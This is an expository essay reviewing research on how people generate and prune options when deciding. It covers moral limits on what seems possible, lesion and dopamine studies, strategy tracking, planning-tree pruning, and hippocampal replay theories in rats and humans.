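Someone whose car breaks down on the way to the airport could call a taxi, phone a friend or hijack the next car. Most people would not seriously consider hijacking one, even though it might work. In *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, Phillips and Cushman (2017) investigated whether people treat such acts as impossible before they have time to think.

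Participants read short stories about people with problems like this one and judged whether various solutions were possible. There were 144 solutions, according to Phillips' summary in TheScienceBreaker, *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*. Some were ordinary, some broke the laws of physics, some were immoral and some were irrational, such as selling the car in exchange for a ride. Half the participants had 1.5 seconds to answer each question, and the other half had time to reflect.

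People nearly always called ordinary actions possible, whether or not they had to hurry. Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017) reports that people with time to reflect called a quarter of the immoral acts impossible, while those who had to answer quickly called as many as half impossible. Phillips puts the figure at almost 40% for quick answers about immoral and irrational acts.

Watkins and Brandt (2019) found the same effect in *The moral landscape of war*, a registered report, meaning that they submitted their plan before collecting the data. The effect also depended on how immoral the act was, with torturing a child among the more extreme examples. They expected the effect to change in stories about war, where killing enemy combatants is permissible, but it did not change in the way they predicted.

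People who call an action "impossible" in a hurry may not mean it literally. In *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, Acierno, Mischel and Phillips wrote 240 actions for 12 stories. In one, Emily has baked a cake for her son's class and finds out that it contains nuts, which one child is allergic to. The actions include serving ice cream instead and lying about the cake. Participants answered one of five questions about every action, such as whether it would be acceptable or whether Emily should do it.

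People who had time to think treated these as different questions. For the immoral actions, the average correlation between answers to any two questions was 0.23, but it rose to 0.83 under time pressure. People in a hurry were also more likely to judge improbable, irrational and physically impossible actions impermissible. Whichever question they were asked, they may have been answering a more general one, such as whether a person would do this.

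Time pressure is only part of the explanation. Acierno and colleagues cite studies in which children aged three to five said that stealing was impossible and would take magic. In *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality* (2025), children gave similar answers about what could happen and what has happened, with small exceptions. For example, they were somewhat more likely to say that a person could have a pet peacock than that anyone had ever had one.

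### Never considered or quickly rejected

These results have two possible explanations. Immoral acts may never become candidates, so the stranded driver does not think of hijacking a car. Or he may think of it and reject it so fast that he hardly notices. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations because the researchers named every action, so participants had already read about the hijacking when they judged it.

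Phillips and Cushman favour the idea that people leave immoral acts out of consideration from the start. Cushman told the Harvard Gazette that this might help people behave well, because an act that seems possible might become tempting. The philosopher Iris Murdoch held that people can choose only among the options they see, and that seeing them depends on moral imagination. *If Veganism Is Not a Choice* applies her view to everyday life. A person with a free afternoon may consider a walk or a film but not burning parked cars, and we would not normally call this a lack of imagination.

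People can think about immoral acts when they need to, as when they lock a door because they can imagine a theft. Phillips told Medical Xpress (*The impossibility of immorality*, 2017) that people may use one way of thinking for their own actions and those of people close to them, and another for foreseeing what others might do.

A special moral filter may also be unnecessary. Hijacking a car is both rare and bad, so if commonness and goodness multiply, it has almost no chance of coming to mind anyway. If it scores 0.05 on each, the product is 0.0025, compared with 0.36 for pasta in the dinner example. On this account, minor, common wrongs should come to mind fairly easily. The figures for lies fit this, since the number that came to mind was much closer to the average than to the ideal. Watkins and Brandt's finding that the degree of immorality matters also suggests a gradual effect rather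 than a fixed barrier.

To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to look for signs that people think of an immoral option before anyone mentions it. In one test, people would read about the broken-down car and, shortly afterward, decide whether a string of letters is a word. People recognize a word faster when they have just thought of something related to it. If the driver's problem brings hijacking to mind, they should recognize "hijack" faster than after an unrelated story. The test would also need stories that mention cars but give no reason to hijack one, since reading about cars could speed up the response by itself.

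Another test could track hand movements. Suppose a hungry person reaches for an apple while a colleague's chocolate bar lies nearby. If her hand drifts more towards the chocolate than towards an equally noticeable stapler, she has probably begun to prepare the forbidden reach. A lack of drift would be harder to interpret, because she might have rejected the chocolate before her hand moved. Asking people to list every option they thought of would be simpler, but many would be reluctant to admit that they had thought of stealing.

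People might differ in whether a wrong action comes to mind at all. An honest employee may never think of taking money from the till, while one who is deep in debt may think of it every evening and have to resist the temptation, even though neither takes any.

### Options learned from other people

Many of the options in a person's memory come from other people. Smaldino and Richerson divide the influences on option generation into psychological and biological ones, such as biases in perception and networks of associations in memory, and social and cultural ones. Culture affects which options people prefer and determines many of the options they know about. A cook can think of risotto because other people invented it and she learned about it from them.

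Some useful actions are very hard to discover alone. In 1861, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died beside Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people regularly found enough to eat. Burke and Wills knew that the Yandruwandha ate a fern called nardoo, and ate a lot of it themselves, but apparently did not prepare it the same way. Poorly prepared nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Nothing about the plant's appearance suggests that it needs special preparation, so the explorers were unlikely to think of it.

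Other people's ideas can also narrow a search. In 1991, David Jansson and Steven Smith asked designers to come up with products such as a spill-proof coffee cup. Designers who first saw an example with obvious faults repeated those faults more often than designers who had not seen it, even when the instructions ruled them out.

Culture also affects how common and how good an action seems. Crickets are an ordinary ingredient in parts of Thailand and Mexico, but a cook in Norway probably wouldn't think of them, even if she would like the taste. If people mostly think of what others around them do, a custom can last even when many people would prefer something else.

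## Brain regions involved in thinking of options

A person can know a subject well and still fail to come up with ideas. In 2000, Vinod Goel and Jordan Grafman described an architect with damage to the front of his brain. According to the review *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex* (2025), he scored average or better on a wide range of neuropsychological tests but had to retire because he could no longer generate designs. When Goel and Grafman asked him to redesign a laboratory, he used his knowledge of architecture skilfully to analyse the problem. But he did not start proposing solutions until two-thirds of the way through the session, and then produced only three unconnected fragments.

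His case suggests that producing options takes more than knowledge. It is hard to tell from a single patient which part of the brain produces them, so researchers have also compared groups of patients, scanned healthy people and given people drugs.

### Damage to the frontal lobes

Fluency tests measure how many different items a person can produce in a fixed time. *Brenda Milner*, an article about the neuropsychologist, describes patients with left frontal damage who had low verbal fluency but normal verbal recall. Patients with left temporal damage showed the opposite pattern. The ability to produce words and the ability to recall words learned earlier can therefore be impaired separately.

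Patients with right frontal damage had normal verbal fluency but did badly on a test in which they had five minutes to draw as many abstract doodles as possible. They drew few designs, repeated similar ones and often broke the rules by drawing recognizable things such as stick people. A low score can have several causes, including trouble stopping repetition or keeping an instruction in mind.

*Creative brains* proposes that the right prefrontal cortex supports vague, unfinished ideas while the left fills in definite details. Damage on the right would then make people settle on a solution too soon, which would shrink the consideration set even if they knew about other options. This is still a hypothesis, and the architect's more obvious problem was getting started. *Dynamic Hippocampal and Prefrontal Contributions to Memory Processes and Representations* reports that people with damage to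 the frontal pole, the foremost part of the brain, typically do poorly on standard tests of creative thinking. But *Frontal lobe neurology and the creative mind* points out that very few patient studies have tested whether prefrontal regions are essential to creativity.

Peters, Fellows and Sheldon (2017) studied problems closer to everyday decisions. They found that people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe had trouble producing effective solutions to open-ended problems, such as how to make friends after moving to a new neighbourhood. To solve such a problem, a person has to both think of something to do and recognize that it would work.

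These patients may fail at the second part, since the same region is sensitive to value. In a human version of the devaluation test, patients with ventromedial damage kept choosing a food after eating their fill of it, even though they rated its pleasantness normally. They seemed unable to use what they knew about the food when choosing.

The region may also help people exclude options. In *Contrasting Effects of Medial and Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex Lesions on Credit Assignment*, Noonan, Chau and colleagues tested an idea from macaque research that the medial orbitofrontal cortex keeps a decision confined to the relevant options. Patients with damage there chose more erratically than healthy people when a valuable but distracting alternative was present. Holton (2024) found that ventromedial damage made people less committed to a goal they had chosen, which helped them in situations where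 most people persist too long. Both findings are about how people treat options they already have.

The location of the damage also differs from one patient to the next. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) explain that the damage usually results from tumour surgery, burst blood vessels, strokes or head injuries. It often covers several areas, so it can disrupt memory, valuation and planning together.

### Brain activity while people generate options

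In 2013, Stefan Kaiser and colleagues scanned people while they thought of options for simple everyday situations and then chose among them. *Cognitive and Affective Aspects of Creative Option Generation in Everyday Life Situations* describes a version of the task with 70 short scenarios. Each scenario appears for four seconds. The participant then has eight seconds to think silently of things to do, pressing a button for each one, and another eight seconds to say them aloud. Finally, the participant chooses one by pressing the number that matches its place in the order. Unlike a list written afterwards, the button presses record roughly when each option came to mind.

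Kaiser and colleagues found that generating options engaged the anterior prefrontal cortex, at the front of the frontal lobes. The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex was more active when people chose among options they had generated than when they chose among options the experimenter supplied, and their choices also differed. Experiments that supply the options may therefore not fully show how people choose among their own. In a separate behavioural study, scores on cognitive tests suggested that people retrieve many of their options from long-term memory.

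The scans show which regions are active during the task, but not whether people need those regions to think of options. Someone thinking of options is also remembering the scenario, keeping track of earlier answers and preparing to speak.

Some behavioural evidence suggests that option generation is a single, general ability. *The cognitive underpinnings of option generation in everyday life decision-making* measured a wide range of cognitive functions in 157 people and asked them to come up with options in different everyday situations. The same underlying abilities mattered across the situations. Option generation could still be a combination of skills that people also use for other things.

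Seghezzi, Yon and Haggard (2025), in *Voluntary action as problem-solving*, note that research on executive function has studied how people coordinate long sequences of actions, while research on voluntary action has studied how people start actions on their own. They argue that complex problems with several possible solutions require people to do both. If so, brain scans of people coming up with their own solutions should show activity linked to both planning and generating ideas.

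### Dopamine and the number of options

Drugs provide a more direct test because the experimenter decides who takes them and when. In *Dopamine Modulates Option Generation for Behavior*, Ang, Manohar and colleagues (2018) gave people four minutes to draw as many different paths as they could between two points on a touchscreen. The task required no words or special knowledge. All the paths stayed visible, so participants did not have to remember them.

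Ang and colleagues counted the paths and measured how unusual each one was. To compare two paths, they marked 200 equally spaced points along each, added up the distances between matching points and accounted for the curves. They treated mirror images as alike. A path's uniqueness was its distance from the most similar path drawn by anyone in the project.

Among 96 healthy people, those who drew more paths tended to draw less unusual ones (correlation −0.62). The researchers then tested 35 people with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine-producing neurons, once on their usual medication and once after stopping it overnight. In a separate double-blind experiment, 29 healthy older people took cabergoline, which activates one type of dopamine receptor, in one session and a placebo in the other.

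The table shows the average change divided by how much the change varied between people, calculated from the published test statistics. A value of 0.5 means the average change was half as large as that variation.

| Measure | Parkinson's patients on medication | Healthy people on cabergoline |
|---|---|---|
| Number of paths | 0.76 higher | 0.65 higher |
| Average uniqueness | 0.64 lower | 0.40 lower |
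| Range of paths explored | 0.37 lower | 0.43 lower |

Dopamine led people to produce more options, but the options were more ordinary on average. But people who draw faster naturally draw more similar paths. When Ang and colleagues compared paths that took equally long to draw, the paths drawn on either drug were more unusual.

A patient on medication might draw more paths only because moving is easier. To test this, the researchers added tasks in which participants drew straight lines quickly, reached for one target at a time, or picked any of 24 targets on the screen. The increase in paths was unrelated to changes on any of these tasks, and dopamine did not increase the number of targets people reached in the two target tasks. A purely physical explanation is therefore unlikely.

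Dopamine might have made participants more willing to spend four minutes on a dull task for no extra reward, and this explanation is harder to rule out. People who said they were more motivated in daily life drew more paths (a correlation of 0.56 in the healthy group). The control tasks do not fully test this explanation, because they lasted 90 seconds or less and needed no inventiveness. All paths were equally good, so the experiment shows that dopamine affects how many options people produce, but not whether it helps them think of good ones.

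### What the hippocampus contributes

The hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe, is essential for forming new memories of events. In *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions*, Bakkour, Palombo and colleagues (2019) asked whether it also helps people choose between familiar foods, a task that does not seem to require such memories.

Thirty healthy young people bid for foods in an auction to show how much they valued each one. In a scanner, they then chose one food from each of 150 pairs. In another task, they judged whether a cloud of flickering dots was mostly blue or mostly yellow. They took longer to decide when the foods were close in value or the colours were close to balanced. Hippocampal activity rose with decision time more for the foods than for the dots, even when the researchers controlled for difficulty.

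Bakkour and colleagues next tested six patients with amnesia, who had damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas, and 14 healthy people of similar age, education and verbal ability. The patients judged the dots as quickly and accurately as the healthy people. But they took almost twice as long to choose between foods, and their choices matched their own earlier ratings less well. They still usually chose the food they had rated higher, so they had not forgotten what they liked.

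Both foods were on the screen, so this experiment is about gathering evidence rather than generating options. Someone who likes crisps and chocolate equally might imagine eating each one, or recall the last time she had it, until one seems better. Bakkour and colleagues suggest that the patients kept trying to do this and failed, then relied on a cruder sense of value. They acknowledge that they could not identify exactly what the hippocampus does during the delay. *Remembering to choose the future* (Fellows, 2019), a commentary on the experiment, also describes the hippocampus as necessary for assessing different options.

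Other results connect the hippocampus with valuation. People with hippocampal damage make intransitive choices, such as preferring an apple to a banana, a banana to a pear and a pear to an apple. *Evidence for hippocampal dependence of value-based decisions* found that these choices resemble those of people with ventromedial damage, and suggested that memories in the hippocampus supply information for value calculations elsewhere in the brain. However, ventromedial damage makes choices erratic without slowing them the way hippocampal damage does.

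*What Are Memories For?* (Biderman, Bakkour and Shohamy) reviews a task in which people must learn which first choice usually leads to which second one. Amnesic patients earned about as much as healthy people but relied more on repeating whatever had just brought a reward, meaning they used cached values more and context-specific values less.

The hippocampus may also help generate options, at least when they are built from memories of events. Biderman and colleagues describe a patient known as K.C., who could give no details when asked what he would be doing the next day. Other patients with hippocampal damage imagine future events, such as a vacation, in less detail than healthy people do. In 2011, Signy Sheldon and colleagues found that people with temporal lobe epilepsy, which often affects the hippocampus, came up with fewer relevant steps for solving open-ended social problems.

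Yet hippocampal damage does not reduce every kind of fluency. Bakkour and colleagues' six patients had also taken a test of naming words that begin with F, A or S. None scored more than 1.1 standard deviations below average, and one scored well above it. People can search for such words by sound and spelling, but coming up with a plan for making friends draws more on past experience. This may explain why the damage affects planning more than word naming, though six patients are too few to be sure.

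### Keeping track of alternative strategies

A person also needs to know when to look for something new to do. Collins and Koechlin (2012), in *Reasoning, Learning, and Creativity*, studied this with a task in which people learn by trial and error which key to press for each digit they see. The correct pairing of digits and keys changes without warning. In some sessions, old pairings return, and in others, each pairing is new. The feedback is occasionally wrong, so one error does not prove that the pairing has changed.

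Collins and Koechlin call each pairing a strategy. In their theory, people estimate how likely it is that each of a few strategies fits the present situation. After each result, they update the estimates. In a simplified form,

new probability of strategy i = old probability of i × P(result | i) / Σ (old probability of k × P(result | k))

where P(result | i) is how likely the result would be if strategy i were correct, and Σ adds up the products for all the strategies k, including the possibility that none of the known ones is correct.

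Suppose someone using strategy A presses a key and gets an error message. Strategy B would have called for a different key, and strategy C for the same one.

| Strategy | Probability before | Chance of this error | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (in use) | 60% | 10% | 19% |
| B | 20% | 90% | 56% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| None of these | 10% | 70% | 22% |

Strategy B is now more likely than not to be right, so she switches to it. If none of her strategies had passed 50%, she would have put together a new one from strategies stored in long-term memory and tried it out. According to the theory, people start to generate options when all the strategies they are keeping track of seem unreliable.

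Tracking every strategy a person has learned would take too much computation, according to *An evolutionary computational theory of prefrontal executive function in decision-making*. The theory therefore assumes that people track only a few, and that the frontopolar cortex monitors whichever of these are not in use. Collins and Koechlin concluded from computational models and people's behaviour that the limit is three or four. In a 2014 imaging study, Maël Donoso, Collins and Koechlin reported that frontopolar and lateral prefrontal activity reflected the reliability of two or three alternatives to the current strategy.

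The estimated number of strategies a person tracks depends on the model, because nobody can count them directly. It also isn't a limit on how many actions the person considers. The strategy "cook whatever is in the fridge" can bring several dishes to mind, and a cook following it may keep "order a takeaway" in reserve without considering particular restaurants.

### Whether generation and valuation fail separately

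If generating options and valuing them are different processes, some people should have trouble with one but not the other. People with apathy are a natural group in which to look for this. *A Goal Intervention Improves Language Fluency* describes apathy as a reduction in voluntary, purposeful, self-initiated behaviour, and notes that researchers distinguish several forms. A person with apathy may do little because no ideas come to her, or because none of her ideas seems worth the effort.

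Among Ang and colleagues' healthy participants, more apathetic people produced fewer paths, which fits the first explanation. But among people with Parkinson's disease, apathy had no clear relation to the number or uniqueness of the paths. The review *Brain mechanisms underlying apathy* notes the same contrast. Other research has linked apathy in Parkinson's disease to sensitivity to reward, so Ang and colleagues suggest that apathy in these patients may come mainly from problems in evaluating options. In that case, valuation would be impaired without a problem in generating options. However, a study of 35 patients could have missed a modest relation between apathy and option generation.

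*The effect of apathy and compulsivity on planning and stopping* found that people who scored higher on its measure of apathy tended to search too often, because they persisted with what they were already doing. Apathy therefore does not always mean looking for too few options.

Schizophrenia often involves apathy too. *Mechanisms Underlying Motivational Dysfunction in Schizophrenia* reports consistent problems in weighing rewards against effort. Patients with these symptoms seem to enjoy pleasant experiences normally but expect less enjoyment from future ones. In 2015, Matthias Hartmann and colleagues linked apathy in schizophrenia to generating fewer options for action. The two problems may occur together, and expecting little enjoyment could cause people to generate fewer options, since they have less reason to keep thinking of things to do.

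Cabergoline, the dopamine drug that increased the number of paths, can also affect valuation. In *Dopamine Modulates Dynamic Decision-Making during Foraging*, it changed how 29 healthy older people used information about the rewards available elsewhere when deciding whether to leave a place.

The best evidence for a separate generation stage would come from giving two groups of patients the same two tests and finding that one group thinks of few options but chooses well from a list, while the other thinks of many but chooses badly. The architect may fit the first pattern and apathetic Parkinson's patients the second, but they took different tests. Left frontal patients' low verbal fluency is weaker evidence because it could reflect a problem with language. The path-drawing task avoids that problem, but its paths do not differ in value, so it cannot show whether people who draw few paths would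 choose well among them.

Finding two such groups would still not show that the brain finishes generating options before it starts to value them. If cached values affect what comes to mind, as Morris and colleagues propose, some valuation happens during the search. Researchers could test the order using electrodes implanted in people with epilepsy. They would first record the activity that each of several dishes evokes when the patient sees it, and then ask her to think of something for dinner. A value signal that appeared after the activity for curry would support separate stages. If the signal were already present as curry came to mind, the search and the valuation would overlap.

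## Choosing which branches of a plan to evaluate

Many decisions concern a sequence of actions in which each step changes what a person can do next. Someone with a free day in an unfamiliar city might have three options in each of ten hours, which gives her 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible plans. Comparing them at one second each would take her more than 16 hours.

Researchers draw such problems as a decision tree, which branches wherever the person has a choice. Leaving out an option saves the most work near the start of the tree. Ruling out one activity for the first hour removes 19,683 possible days, but ruling one out for the last hour, after a particular sequence of nine activities, removes only one. If just two of the three activities come to mind each hour, 1,024 possible days remain, less than 2% of the total.

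### Stopping at a large loss

One way to save effort is to stop following a branch as soon as something bad happens on it. Cutting off part of a decision tree without evaluating it is called pruning. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) tested whether people prune at large losses even when the losses are worth accepting.

Forty-six volunteers moved among six boxes on a screen. Two buttons led from each box to two other boxes, and each move had a fixed payoff: a gain of 140 or 20 pence, a loss of 20 pence, or a large loss. After learning the layout, participants repeatedly started from a random box and had two to eight moves to earn as much as they could. With eight moves, there were 256 possible sequences. Half the time, participants had to enter their last two to four moves together, without seeing the result of each move before choosing the next.

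The large loss was 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the group. The table shows two routes from the same box when a participant had three moves.

| Large loss | Earnings on the route that avoids it | Earnings on the route through it |
|---|---|---|
| 70 pence | −20 + 20 − 20 = −20 | −70 − 20 + 140 = +50 |
| 100 pence | −20 + 20 − 20 = −20 | −100 − 20 + 140 = +20 |
| 140 pence | −20 + 20 − 20 = −20 | −140 − 20 + 140 = −20 |

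In the 140-pence group, pruning at a large loss cost nothing because an equally good route always avoided the loss. In the other groups, pruning could cost money, and it cost the most when the large loss was 70 pence.

Huys and colleagues fitted several models to people's choices. In a simplified form, the model with pruning is

value of a move = its payoff + (1 − q) × value of the best next move

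where q is the probability that the person stops thinking at that point and counts the rest of the branch as zero. The model allows q to be different after a large loss than after other moves.

Suppose someone in the 100-pence group has a q of 0.4 after a large loss and 0.2 after any other move. These probabilities are invented. She values the route through the large loss at −100 + 0.6 × (−20 + 0.8 × 140) = −44.8 and the other route at −20 + 0.8 × (20 − 0.8 × 20) = −16.8. She therefore prefers the other route, even though it loses 20 pence overall and the route through the large loss earns 20.

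The estimated probability of stopping was higher after a large loss than after other moves for 14 of the 15 people in the 70-pence group, 12 of 16 in the 100-pence group and 14 of 15 in the 140-pence group. The researchers found no evidence that people pruned less when pruning cost more. They therefore describe pruning as a Pavlovian response, like freezing at a threat, except that it interrupts thought instead of movement.

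A model that assumed people evaluated every sequence to the end predicted 77% of their choices. The best model, which predicted 91%, included both pruning and an attraction to boxes that had led to rewards. One box cost 20 pence to enter but gave access to the 140-pence gain on the next move. With only one move left, participants could no longer collect that gain, and the other button would have earned them 20 pence. They still moved to the box about 40% of the time.

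People might also have avoided the large losses because losing money feels worse than gaining the same amount feels good. Huys and colleagues tested this with models that could weight losses more heavily than gains. Losses counted about 1.4 times as much as equal gains, but the models still fit people's choices better when they included pruning as well.

Participants in the 70-pence group usually took the profitable route through the large loss when they had only three moves to plan, but they tended to miss it when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem. The model could reproduce this pattern with fixed probabilities of stopping, because the effects of stopping build up over several moves. The pattern therefore does not necessarily mean that people prune more when a problem is harder.

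This is good evidence that people undervalue what comes after a large loss. The choices alone cannot show whether participants never thought about the 140-pence gain or noticed it and quickly dismissed it.

Among healthy participants with mild symptoms of low mood, those with more symptoms pruned more at large losses. Huys and colleagues had predicted this link from a theory about serotonin, a chemical messenger that may help suppress behaviour when punishment is expected. *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* later tested people with depression and found that they pruned no more or less than healthy people. The researchers did not measure serotonin, so the result does little to test that part of the theory.

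Pruning at a loss uses a quick valuation of an early step to avoid a slower valuation of what follows. For example, someone might reject a training course because of the fee, without considering the salary it might lead to. This works well when large early losses rarely lead to larger gains, but it can make people reject good plans that begin with a loss.

### Gain and need

Pruning can explain which branches people abandon, but not which ones they should explore first. In 2018, Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed a rule for deciding what to evaluate next. In *Exploring replay* (2025), Antonov and Dayan call their theory influential and extend it to unfamiliar environments.

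The theory concerns an animal that moves through a series of states, such as places in a maze. The animal stores a value, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. This value is the total reward it expects to follow, with later rewards counting for less. The animal can improve a stored value without moving by remembering what happened when it took that action before. In the simplest case,

new Q(s, a) = r + γ × (value of the best action in s′)

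where r is the remembered reward, s′ is the state that came next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose that turning left at a junction brought no immediate reward but led to a corridor where the best action is worth 10. If γ is 0.9, turning left is worth 9.

Computer scientists call such an update a backup. The animal can chain backups to pass information about a reward along a whole route, even one it has never travelled from end to end. Planning is then a form of learning, because each evaluation changes a cached value that the animal can use later.

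An animal with 100 places and four actions in each has 400 values it could update. Mattar and Daw's rule is to choose the one with the highest product of gain and need:

priority(s, a) = gain(s, a) × need(s)

Gain measures how much better the animal would behave in state s after the update:

gain(s, a) = Σ π_new(b | s) × Q_new(s, b) − Σ π_old(b | s) × Q_new(s, b)

Here Σ sums over every action b available in s. π_old and π_new are the probabilities of choosing each action before and after the update, and Q_new is the action's value after the update. Both sums use the new values, so gain measures only the benefit of choosing differently.

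Need measures how often the animal expects to be in state s, with later visits counting for less:

need(s) = Σ γⁱ × P(the animal is in s after i steps)

where Σ adds up over i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The product follows from the fact that one update changes behaviour in only one state. Its total benefit is therefore the extra reward per visit multiplied by the expected number of visits, after discounting.

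Suppose a rat knows two junctions and always takes the turn with the higher value. At each junction it could use a memory to update the value of turning right. The numbers are invented, and γ is 0.9.

| | Distant junction | Nearby junction |
|---|---|---|
| Value of turning left | 4 | 4 |
| Value of turning right before the update | 2 | 3 |
| Value of turning right after the update | 10 | 5.5 |
| Gain | 10 − 4 = 6 | 5.5 − 4 = 1.5 |
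| Expected visits | in 10 steps | in 1, 4 and 7 steps |
| Need | 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 | 0.9 + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁷ = 2.03 |
| Priority | 2.1 | 3.1 |

The rat should update the nearby junction first, although the gain there is only a quarter of the gain at the distant junction. After that update, the rat would already turn right at the nearby junction, so repeating the update has no gain and the rat should update the distant junction next. If the rat expected to reach the distant junction in two steps, the need there would be 0.81 and the priority 4.9, so it should update that junction first.

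If either gain or need is zero, the update has no priority. Learning that the best turn is even better than expected has no gain for this rat, because it would take that turn anyway. Learning that the best turn is worse than expected has gain only if it changes the rat's choice. Suppose turning right is worth 2 and the rat values turning left at 4. If the value of turning left falls to 3, the rat still turns left. If the value falls to 1, the rat turns right instead and gains 1 unit per visit.

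The rule is also circular, as Mattar and Daw acknowledge. To calculate the gain from an update, the animal must know how the update would change its behaviour, which it can't know without doing the update first. The theory therefore describes which memories would be most useful to retrieve but doesn't explain how a brain could find them. Need is easier to estimate, because an animal can learn which places usually follow the one it is in.

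Surprise could serve as a shortcut for estimating gain. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, a 2018 brain-scanning study, describes an algorithm that responds to a result it didn't predict by updating the states and actions that could have led there. This works without advance knowledge of how behaviour will change, but it wastes effort on surprises that don't affect any choice.

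### What the theory explains about replay

Mattar and Daw tested the theory against recordings from the hippocampus, where neurons called place cells each fire when an animal is in a particular place. When a rat pauses or sleeps, its place cells sometimes fire in a rapid sequence that matches a route through a maze, either forward or in reverse. Researchers call this replay.

In Mattar and Daw's theory, the brain updates a value at each place it replays. They simulated an animal on a straight track and in a field with walls, and let it make 20 updates before and after each run. The simulated animal learned faster when it chose updates by priority than when it chose them at random or made none.

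The simulated updates also tended to form sequences. When the animal found an unexpected reward, the largest gain came from updating the step that had just led to it. That update made it useful to update the step before, and so on back along the route. Before a run, need was highest for the places just ahead, so the updates tended to go forward.

Real rats show the same pattern. In 2007, Kamran Diba and György Buzsáki reported that 841 of the 887 forward sequences in rats on a track occurred at the starting end before a run, and 395 of the 464 reverse sequences occurred at the other end after it.

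The theory also explains why changes in reward affect forward and reverse replay differently. In 2016, Ellen Ambrose and colleagues found that rats produced more reverse replay after a larger reward and less after a smaller one, while forward replay hardly changed. In the simulation, a larger reward strengthened the animal's preference for the route, so updating it was useful. A missing reward led to few updates because the animal had no better route.

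A shock is different because the animal can avoid it. In 2017, Chun-Ting Wu and colleagues found that rats replayed the path to a place where they had received a shock and then did not go there. Replaying a path therefore does not always mean that the animal intends to take it. In the theory, this replay is useful because the animal can use it to decide what to avoid.

As the simulated animal learns the environment, updates change its behaviour less, so gain falls and replay becomes rarer. But the animal also settles into regular routes, so need rises for places on those routes. Recordings have shown both patterns, with more replay in new environments and more reactivation of places where the rat has spent more time.

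The original theory assumes that the animal already knows how its environment works. Antonov and Dayan point out that such an animal has no reason to evaluate an action just because it might learn something from trying it. Their version adds the animal's uncertainty about the environment, so the value of an update can also include what the animal would learn by trying an action.

A choice between two gambles illustrates this. One pays off with a known probability of 0.51. The other has an expected probability of 0.50, but the chooser is very unsure of the true probability. The original rule favours the first gamble.

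Suppose the chooser has two turns and thinks the uncertain gamble's chance of winning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If she plays it first and wins, her estimate of that chance rises to 0.67 and she plays it again. If she loses, her estimate falls to 0.33 and she switches to the known gamble, which has a 0.51 chance of winning. Starting with the uncertain gamble gives her 0.50 + (0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.51) = 1.09 wins on average, while playing the known gamble twice gives her 1.02.

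This version gives a reason to consider actions that an animal has rarely or never tried. Antonov and Dayan predict how replay should look when a rat needs to explore a maze, but most of these predictions still need to be tested in experiments. Their method requires the chooser to represent the unfamiliar action as a possibility, so it can't explain how an entirely new idea arises.

### Rats at a choice point

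Some hippocampal sequences represent places ahead of a rat while it is choosing a path. *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal* (Johnson and Redish, 2007) reports recordings from groups of hippocampal neurons in rats running through mazes with T-shaped junctions. The neurons' combined activity showed which place they were representing at each moment. As the rats made a decision, the represented place moved ahead of them, first down one path and then down the other.

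*Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus* (Kay, Chung and colleagues, 2019; published in *Cell* in 2020) found a much more regular version of this. As rats approached a fork, their hippocampal activity alternated between the two paths, representing one path per cycle at 8 cycles per second. With perfect alternation, each path would come up four times a second. The rhythm was strongest just before the rats chose.

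These recordings show that the brain can represent options one after another and switch between them very quickly. Dekleva and colleagues similarly found that monkeys planned one reach at a time.

These findings do not show that the rats compared the values of the paths. Neuroscience News' *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths* reports that the alternation did not seem to directly control which path the rats took, and that neurons could also switch between opposite directions of travel. The rhythm may make the possible paths available to other brain regions, which then evaluate them.

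The experimenters supplied the options, as in the experiments on value neurons, so the recordings show more about how the brain moves between familiar options than about how it finds them.

### Evaluation, learning or memory

Researchers disagree about what these sequences are for. The brain may use them to evaluate actions before a choice, to update values for later choices, or to keep memories from fading. Each possibility leads to different expectations:

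| Possible function | What the brain should replay most | What should suffer if replay is disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating options | Paths the animal could take now | The next choice |
| Updating stored values | Places where new information would improve behaviour | Later choices that depend on those values |
| Preserving memories | Experiences the animal is likely to forget | Later recall of those experiences |

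Some evidence for evaluation comes from rats in an open arena. Before setting off, they tended to replay the route they would take to a remembered goal, even when the goal was in a new place.

In 2021, Anna Gillespie and colleagues got a different result from rats trained on a maze with many arms, where the rewarded arm kept changing. The arms the rats replayed before a choice did not predict which arm they would visit next. The rats more often replayed arms where they had found rewards before and arms they had not visited recently. Gillespie and colleagues concluded that replay helps store memories and does not directly guide the next choice.

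This counts strongly against the idea that replay is simply a plan the rat is about to carry out. It counts less against the idea that replay evaluates options, because someone who considers three restaurants will reject two of them. But if replay evaluates options, we would expect it to favour arms that were plausible choices at the time, and arms the rat had merely neglected for a while were not obviously plausible choices.

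Replays of places an animal seldom visits do not fit the original gain-and-need theory very well either, because such places usually have low need. Forgetting might explain the mismatch. Antonov and Dayan note that an animal can become uncertain even after long training because it forgets. Replaying a neglected place could then restore a value the animal might need later.

In *Human hippocampal replay during rest prioritizes weakly learned information*, Schapiro, McDevitt and colleagues (2018) found direct support in people for the idea that replay maintains memories. Participants studied 15 objects, took a memory test and then rested in a scanner. During the rest, the hippocampus more often replayed the objects they had remembered less well. No choice depended on these objects, so planning would not explain why weaker memories were replayed more.

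The same person may also use replay in different ways at different times. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that before a choice, people replayed possible future paths more strongly when planning was more useful. After seeing the result, they replayed paths they had visited less in the recent past. This fits the idea that replay helps people evaluate options before a choice and maintain memories afterwards. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry, 2018) also found support for both functions, mainly in rodents.

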